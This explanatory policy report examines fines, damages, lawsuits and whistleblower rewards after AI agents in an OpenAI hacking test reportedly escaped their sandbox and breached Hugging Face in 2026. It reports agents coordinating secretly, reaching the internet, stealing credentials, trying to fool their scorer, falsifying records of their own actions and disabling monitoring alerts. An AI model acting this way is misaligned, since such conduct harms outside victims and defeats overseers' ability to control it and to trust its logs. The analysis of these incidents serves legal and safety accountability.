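# Penalties for AI Developers and Rewards for Whistleblowers After Security Breaches

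## What happened, and what are people calling for?

A security breach here means any unauthorised access to computers or data. Outsiders may break into the systems of a company that trains advanced AI models and steal what they find, or the company's own AI may break into someone else's systems. Governments can discourage both kinds of breach by exposing the company to fines, lawsuits and criminal charges. They can also encourage employees to report dangers, which employees often learn of well before regulators do, by giving whistleblowers legal protection and, in some industries, cash rewards.

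The debate about applying these tools to AI developers intensified in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that month when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models and datasets for public use. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models, and lawyers, economists and state officials began to argue about who should pay.

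### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the public internet. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and which drove most of the attack.

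In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. By 26 May some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the software store, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline and closed the gaps they had found, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. The company now concedes that some early signals "could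 have triggered an earlier response".

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into part of the infrastructure that serves Hugging Face's users. They ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained passwords, access keys and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real alarms from noise, detected the intrusion, but the exact day is unclear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, gives the date only as "earlier this week". Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, estimates around 13 or 14 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting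 it. If the attack was over by 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it earlier than Tabarrok thought.

On 16 July Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company said it had gone to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert went off inside OpenAI because agents had been extending their control over the company's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably looking at one incident. Hugging Face learned who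 had attacked it about nine days after the compromise began.

OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July and credited its own security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert, but the fuller account in August shows that the link to Hugging Face was based partly on Hugging Face's own findings. A week after the first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts at four other services, and a few more in other tests.

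On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a 91-page independent analysis with Redwood Research, an AI safety group (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the source of the figures that most later commentary repeats. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI had first described the motive as stealing the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were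 impossible to solve because of an error in the test.

METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but anyone who had to prove in court what an AI system did would depend on such records.

OpenAI had some control over what METR's investigation could examine and publish. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript they read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes in training or OpenAI's handling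 of the incident. The public therefore has little beyond OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May and June and what they decided to do about it, which is the question that matters most for blame.

### Who bore the cost

Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, cancelled and replaced credentials, and brought in outside forensic specialists. To reconstruct the attack, it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI models it first tried for this analysis refused to help because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its disclosure did not say how much the attack or the response cost.

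The breach harmed OpenAI too. It shut down ExploitGym, locked the research model away and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI had chosen to run the test and stood to learn from it, while Hugging Face had no say in it. This is what Tabarrok means when he calls the breach "a classic externality", the economists' term for harm that falls on people outside the activity that causes it. A company that does not bear such harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

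### The other incidents of 2026

After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), Anthropic had left the test environments unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". Axios reported that the company disclosed the intrusions in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. According to the legal analysis that Slabe cites, state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

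California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, weeks before they reached Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the claim.

According to the same complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop it. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they do not amount to 80 confirmed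 cyberattacks. They also do not show that OpenAI is worse than its rivals, since a developer that searched less thoroughly would have fewer cases to report. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's spokesman, every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

Hugging Face, the victim of one breach, noticed it before the developer whose AI was responsible. Anthropic found its three breaches only because someone else's breach prompted it to look. In both cases the developer was at first unaware of what its AI had done, so a rule requiring companies to report what they know would have produced no reports until the developer found out.

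All of these are breaches that developers commit through their AI, but developers can also be breached themselves. The intruder is usually after the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The developer is then a victim, but if it guarded the weights badly, it may also be at fault towards everyone the stolen model could harm. Hugging Face, an AI company, was in a milder version of this position in July, when it lost private code and credentials to an intruder. In a third situation, customers misuse a model that is working as sold. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, gives the example of state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in an attempt to compromise American government systems, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that case, nobody had broken into Anthropic, and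 Claude had not exceeded its limits unprompted.

### Penalties, damages and rewards

People who say that OpenAI "should pay" may mean different kinds of payment. A penalty is money that a company pays as a sanction, normally to the state, so it would not compensate Hugging Face. Damages go to the victim and ordinarily match the victim's loss, so an award to Hugging Face would cover the cost of its rebuilt servers and its staff's lost days. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, a sum above the loss, to punish or deter.

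Whether a company owes damages depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, the usual rule in American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities that remain dangerous even when everyone takes care. Porcaro gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which may be necessary to build a tunnel but may still send debris somewhere unexpected.

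In the July breach, the choice between negligence and strict liability would change what a court had to decide. A negligence case against OpenAI would be about whether it was reasonable to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and to resume testing two days after the alert of 5 July. OpenAI could answer that it had removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the weak points it knew of, and that the agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. A judge or jury would have to decide what a careful AI developer does in that position, in a field with hardly any settled practice. Under strict liability, none of this would matter, and Hugging Face would need to show that OpenAI's agents caused the harm and how much harm there was.

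A whistleblower is an insider, usually an employee or contractor, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The law can protect whistleblowers from retaliation by forbidding employers to dismiss or otherwise punish them, and by providing remedies if employers do so anyway. It can also offer whistleblowers a reward, or bounty, which is usually a share of the penalty that results from their tip. When the reward is a share of the penalty, the size of the penalty limits the size of the reward, so the debate over rewards is tied to the debate over penalties.

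The calls for whistleblower rewards after July are understandable, because some people at OpenAI had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet in May, and others had looked into the alert in June, weeks before Hugging Face knew anything. But a reward would have made no difference unless one of them had recognised that what they saw was dangerous enough to report, and OpenAI's account suggests that the people in charge did not recognise how significant it was.

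### Who is calling for what

The victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, made two requests of OpenAI rather than suing or asking for a penalty. He wanted the complete traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did, and $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers to build better defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the demands on 27 July, and *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) notes that OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither. METR's later access to some 1,300 transcripts partly met the first request, though on OpenAI's terms and without a full public release.

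Both requests would benefit the whole field, so neither is for compensation in the ordinary sense. Delangue presents the breach as everybody's problem, which fits his company's long-standing case for openness in AI. Slabe gives a more commercial explanation, arguing that a smaller firm that depends on the wider AI industry has good reason to prefer a partnership to a lawsuit. He adds that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately, though outsiders cannot know. Either way, a system that relies on victims to sue may produce few lawsuits from the victims best placed to bring them.

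Others did turn to the law. By 29 September a public interest law group had sued OpenAI on the argument that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as reported by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Among those who want new rules, the main proposals are these:

- Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wants strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI, which he places in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals.
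- Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would reach the same result by having courts or state legislatures treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting.
- Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new criminal offence for companies whose AI causes serious harm, with a defence for those that can prove they took reasonable precautions.
- Beri and Baker call for whistleblower rewards.

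Porcaro calls for "stiff financial penalties", but the money would go to the people harmed, so in the terms above he is asking for damages. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for compensating victims and wants the offence he proposes to apply alongside it.

Less formal suggestions came from online discussions. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, thought existing ideas were enough, and gave the example of a vicious dog's owner who puts up a poor fence, fails to watch the dog, and is criminally liable when it escapes and attacks someone. The dog owner is at fault because the fence was bad, which is closer to negligence and to Slabe's offence than to Weil's comparison with wild animals, whose keepers are liable however good the cage was. Another commenter there wanted the law to require developers to test hacking ability only on machines not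 connected to the internet. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a critic of the limits OpenAI had placed on METR wanted Congress to consider compulsory outside investigation of serious incidents, with the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a crash.

Some people doubt that the breach calls for special treatment. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about a rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. According to Jacobs, some security researchers blame ordinary human error in configuring the test environment. This disagreement affects the choice of liability rule. Negligence law can already deal with the escape if a competent engineer could have prevented it, but strict liability looks more attractive if no reasonable amount of care would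 have been enough.

Calls for heavy penalties and calls for whistleblower rewards still seem to come mostly from different people. Porcaro and Slabe both write at length about making companies answer for harm, but neither mentions whistleblowers. Tabarrok makes a point about externalities that could support a charge on developers, but does not propose one or discuss rewards. Part of the reason may be that Hugging Face had already announced the breach they were writing about and OpenAI had already admitted its part. That left open what the company should owe, while rewards matter more for breaches that no outsider has noticed.

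## What penalties can developers already face?

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach rely mainly on general laws about hacking and unfair business practices. Newer statutes, written for developers of advanced AI, allow much larger fines, but mostly for failing to plan, disclose or report rather than for a break-in itself.

### Computer-crime law

The obvious laws to apply to a break-in are those against hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's equivalent, section 502 of the Penal Code, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Prosecutors can bring charges under either law, and victims can sue for their losses, though the federal law normally requires losses of at least $5,000 in a year. California also allows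 punitive damages if the victim shows malice, fraud or oppression.

The criminal fines are small for a large company. An organisation convicted of a federal felony generally faces a fine of at most $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. The highest fine in section 502 is $10,000.

Intent would be hard to prove. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and courts usually judge what a company knew or intended by what its people knew or intended. A plaintiff's best argument is that staff had seen enough to know what would happen when OpenAI restarted its tests in July despite the earlier escapes. But staff could have known about those escapes without knowing that the agents would break into another company, so a court could find that OpenAI acted recklessly but not knowingly.

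According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the plaintiffs in a September lawsuit cite METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that in an email, it would be strong evidence against the employer. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's reasoning the same way.

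Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming its agents. But it does not clearly satisfy the requirement of knowledge, because OpenAI could accept responsibility for what its agents did and still argue that nobody at the company knowingly accessed anything.

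### Negligence claims by victims

A victim that cannot prove knowledge can sue for negligence instead. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused its loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects most victims to have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

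The victim may not need to explain what happened inside the model to show fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court could reasonably infer fault from the event alone when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. A plaintiff could argue the same about an agent that leaves a sealed test and breaks into a stranger's servers. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI says its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and even a careful company can miss such a flaw.

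No statute caps negligence damages, but the victim recovers only what it lost. Hugging Face's losses look modest compared with what a similar attack on a hospital or bank might cause. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators found the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. American courts also often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Much of the cost of responding to a cyberattack may fall into that category.

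Hugging Face has indicated that it will not sue, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The company agreed in September to be bought by Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and may want to avoid a dispute with one.

From December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial software, including AI. It compensates only individuals, so it would not help a business in Hugging Face's position.

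### The public-interest suit

The victim was unwilling to sue, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST does not believe that any AI agent has hacked it, so it cannot claim a victim's losses under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an unfair business practice, and alleges that OpenAI violated section 502. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

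To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost its own money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. This claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that an organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. OpenAI could still argue that briefing people about AI safety is LASST's ordinary work.

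Even if LASST won, OpenAI would not face a civil penalty, because only public prosecutors can collect those under the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST is not asking for damages either. LASST wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. That order might not have prevented the July breach, since OpenAI can say that it did not know what its agents were doing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST also wants the court to require changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, which would go further than a ban on knowing access.

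OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that the same legal theory could apply to other AI companies' incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued seven weeks later on behalf of the people of California. A state attorney general does not need to have lost anything to sue, and can ask for penalties that LASST cannot. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, with room to add up to 100 more, and makes two claims.

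The unfair-competition claim covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, but removed safeguards from dangerous models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

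To prove public nuisance, California must show that OpenAI's conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts everyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of the tests. Most of the harm has not happened, so the claim depends on how a court treats potential harm to the public. If OpenAI points out that the known intrusions reached a limited number of organisations, California can answer that each intrusion was a matter of luck, because OpenAI did not choose the targets.

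To show a pattern, the state describes incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control by the time of the suit, although the company had told investigators of more than 80.

The allegation that may best support a court order concerns 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, better detection alone would not have fixed the problem. California also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, the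 Associated Press reports.

California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered it through its own alert on 19 July. California's version makes OpenAI's monitoring look worse, though in both versions OpenAI discovered the attack about a week late.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or in October, according to International Business Times UK. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and accuses it of stonewalling. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according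 to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Pusateri said in a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem.

Pusateri's main reply, also given to CBS News, is that California seems to be singling out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the problem is industry-wide, but a company cannot normally escape an unfair-competition claim by showing that its rivals did the same. His argument would carry more weight in a negligence case, where industry practice helps a court decide what reasonable care is, although a court can still find a whole industry careless. Bonta may also pursue other developers. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged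 AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too.

The state has not yet proved any of this. The most recent report on the case, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* (about 23 November), covers a newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations. The report mentions no new steps in court.

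### How to count violations

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. In an unrelated complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General's Office describes such penalties as "mandatory". A judge who finds a violation must therefore impose a penalty, but can set it below the $2,500 limit.

The Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on what the judge decides to count. The table shows the maximum total for several possible ways of counting. The 17,600 actions are the steps that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed from the attack.

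| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum, one defendant | Maximum, two defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |

None of these counts is a prediction. Some losses of control may have broken no law, and many of the recorded actions were probably harmless on their own. A judge might also decide that 700 agents working together committed one violation rather than 700.

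The claim about misleading statements could produce a far larger penalty, because a court can count the people who received a statement or the copies a company distributed. California won about $302 million in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), where an appeals court upheld penalties of $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and counted each one, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California would first have to prove that the safety statements were misleading, and then persuade the judge to count customers. Assurances about research sandboxes are also less relevant to someone buying ChatGPT than information about an implant is to a surgeon.

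### The injunction and the profits

The other remedies could cost OpenAI more than the civil penalties unless the court accepts a very high count of violations. NPR reports that California wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". According to International Business Times UK, the equitable relief includes disgorgement (giving up the profits from the misconduct) and the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

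Disgorgement has no fixed limit per violation, but it is hard to work out which profits came from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI never sold the research model that drove most of the July attack. California could argue that OpenAI saved money by testing without proper safeguards, or that customers paid for its products because they believed its assurances. OpenAI could reply that few customers chose ChatGPT for the security of its test environments. The award could range from nothing to a very large sum.

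An injunction would affect how OpenAI works from then on. A judge could require test machines with no internet connection, or a person with the authority to stop each run. These conditions would cost money, but the delay might do more harm to a company competing to release the next model. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its latest models in September, after the cases involving US government websites became public, but it could not end a court order when it chose. Violating the order would bring further penalties of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and the court could also hold the company in contempt.

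Under the public-nuisance claim, a court can also order abatement, which requires a company to remove the nuisance or pay for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order making paint manufacturers fund the removal of lead paint from older homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Hugging Face has already cleaned up its servers, so abatement against OpenAI would more likely mean changes to OpenAI's testing than a fund of that size.

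### Other states and federal agencies

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the breach, over alleged harms to ChatGPT users. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and it wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

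On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used this case to ask for a temporary injunction blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. This went further than anyone else had. To win the injunction, Florida would have to connect a request about model development to a lawsuit that was originally about chatbot users. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users by the time California filed its case. Those suits do not directly concern hacking.

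Other states are still gathering evidence about the breach. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August under the state's consumer-protection code. Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about Hugging Face. Such a request is an early step and does not mean that a state will sue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the company can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks that order. The investigation is therefore more likely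 to lead to required changes than to a large fine in the near term.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee have also written to Altman with questions about the breach. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot fine OpenAI.

### Fines under AI safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models, but its penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish required safety documents, makes certain false or misleading statements, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

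To show that the attack on Hugging Face violated SB 53, Bonta would need to connect it to one of those failures. According to the legal analysis that Slabe cites, state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It might be easier to claim that OpenAI ignored its own published framework. The cover page of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but the state could still try to use a violation of SB 53 as one of the unlawful practices behind the unfair-competition claim.

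Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The legislature passed limits ten times as high in 2025, but the governor negotiated them down before the law was finished. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the incidents of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

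Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission must find that the provider broke the act's rules intentionally or negligently, or that it failed to cooperate, for example by giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must also consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

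A fine for the July breach is unlikely for two reasons. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the damage. The same exclusion could protect other developers whose agents escape during internal tests, which is when most of the known incidents happened.

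These laws fit better when someone steals a developer's model. The EU requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, so a theft that exposed weak protection could lead to a fine. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it secures unreleased model weights, and the developer can face a penalty for not doing what it published. A negligence suit over the same theft would be harder to win, because someone harmed by the stolen model would have to show that the developer's poor security caused the harm, even though the thief and perhaps a later user also chose to act as they did.

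### How the maximum penalties compare

The last column assumes a company with a $20 billion turnover. For laws that set a limit per violation, it also assumes 80 proven violations by one defendant. These assumptions make the limits comparable, but 80 losses of control would not necessarily be 80 violations of any of these laws.

| Law | Who can seek the penalty | What they must prove | Limit | Illustrative maximum |
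|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and other public prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation | $200,000 |
| Florida consumer-protection law | State authorities | An unfair or deceptive practice | $10,000 per violation | $800,000 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A failure to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework, or a prohibited false statement | $1 million per violation | $80 million |
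| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | A violation of the act's safety and reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $238 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | An intentional or negligent violation, or a failure to cooperate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

Assuming 80 violations makes the penalties under the American AI laws look larger. A developer that failed to report one incident would face at most $1 million under SB 53, or 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover. The EU could in principle impose its maximum fine of 3% of turnover for a single serious violation.

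## How large must a penalty be to change a developer's conduct?

A $1 million fine may persuade one company to change how it tests its models and have no effect on another, depending on how much each would save by not changing and how likely each thinks it is to get caught. Economists have a simple formula for the right penalty. It gives believable figures for the kind of damage AI developers have done so far, but for the catastrophes that worry people most, it gives figures larger than any company could pay.

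### Making the developer pay for harm to others

The argument for a penalty starts from the harm to outsiders, or externality, that Tabarrok saw in the July breach. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) contrasts outsiders with a company's customers, who can demand compensation or switch to a competitor if they are harmed. This gives the company some reason to look after its customers. Outsiders have no such leverage, and Hugging Face, for example, could not have avoided the July attack by switching to a competitor.

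Suppose a developer could seal off its test machines for $6 million, and that otherwise its agents will do $10 million of damage to other companies. The seal is worth buying, but the developer would bear the whole cost and get none of the benefit. If it had to pay for the damage, it would buy the seal. If the seal cost $15 million, it would rather pay for the damage, and most economists would accept that result because the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents.

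The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest case he considers, the authorities catch every offender, and the fine should equal the harm from one more offence plus the cost of catching the offender.

Because some offenders escape detection, the usual rule is to set the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is $10 million and the chance is 25%, the penalty should be $40 million. A developer that causes four such incidents will on average pay for one of them, and $40 million covers the harm from all four. People often call this Becker's rule, although Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They also add the cost of imposing the fine, so if the state spent $2 million on the case, the penalty would be $42 million. Any damages the developer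 pays to the victim count towards this amount, because deterrence depends on the total it expects to pay.

A 10% chance of a $100 million penalty has the same expected payment as a certain $10 million penalty, and the government would spend less on investigators. Becker saw that this makes very high fines with little enforcement look attractive. But he also observed in *Crime and Punishment* that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe.

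### When the estimates are wrong

The formula's result is only as accurate as its estimates of the harm and the chance of detection. The table shows what happens if the penalty stays at $40 million but either estimate is wrong.

| True harm | True chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | $10 million | Buys any precaution that costs less than the harm |
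| $10 million | 10% | $4 million | Does not buy the $6 million seal |
| $10 million | 50% | $20 million | May spend up to $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm, or give up useful tests |
| $30 million | 25% | $10 million | Ignores precautions that cost between $10 million and $30 million |

The chance of detection is the harder of the two to estimate, because no one can count undetected breaches. According to California, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the losses of control it knew of. That fraction leaves out any that OpenAI missed. Anthropic, for example, did not notice its three intrusions until it went back to look. A developer can also lower the chance of detection by keeping fewer records or looking less carefully.

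Mistakes by courts also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongly penalising a careful company has this effect, just as letting off a careless one does, because a company gains less from taking care if it may have to pay anyway. If courts let off 20% of the companies that should pay and penalise 10% of those that should not, deterrence falls by 30%, so the $10 million expected penalty deters only as much as a $7 million one would if courts made no mistakes.

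A penalty that applies only to careless developers can be set less precisely. If the chance of detection is 25%, any penalty above $24 million makes the $6 million seal worth buying. A much larger penalty does no harm if courts judge care correctly, because the developer can avoid it by being careful.

The penalty should also keep rising with the harm. Otherwise a developer whose agents have already escaped has little financial reason to stop them quickly. The training run of 20 September allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected the escape. A flat fine for the escape would have been the same if staff had stopped the run after two minutes.

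### Do companies respond to fines?

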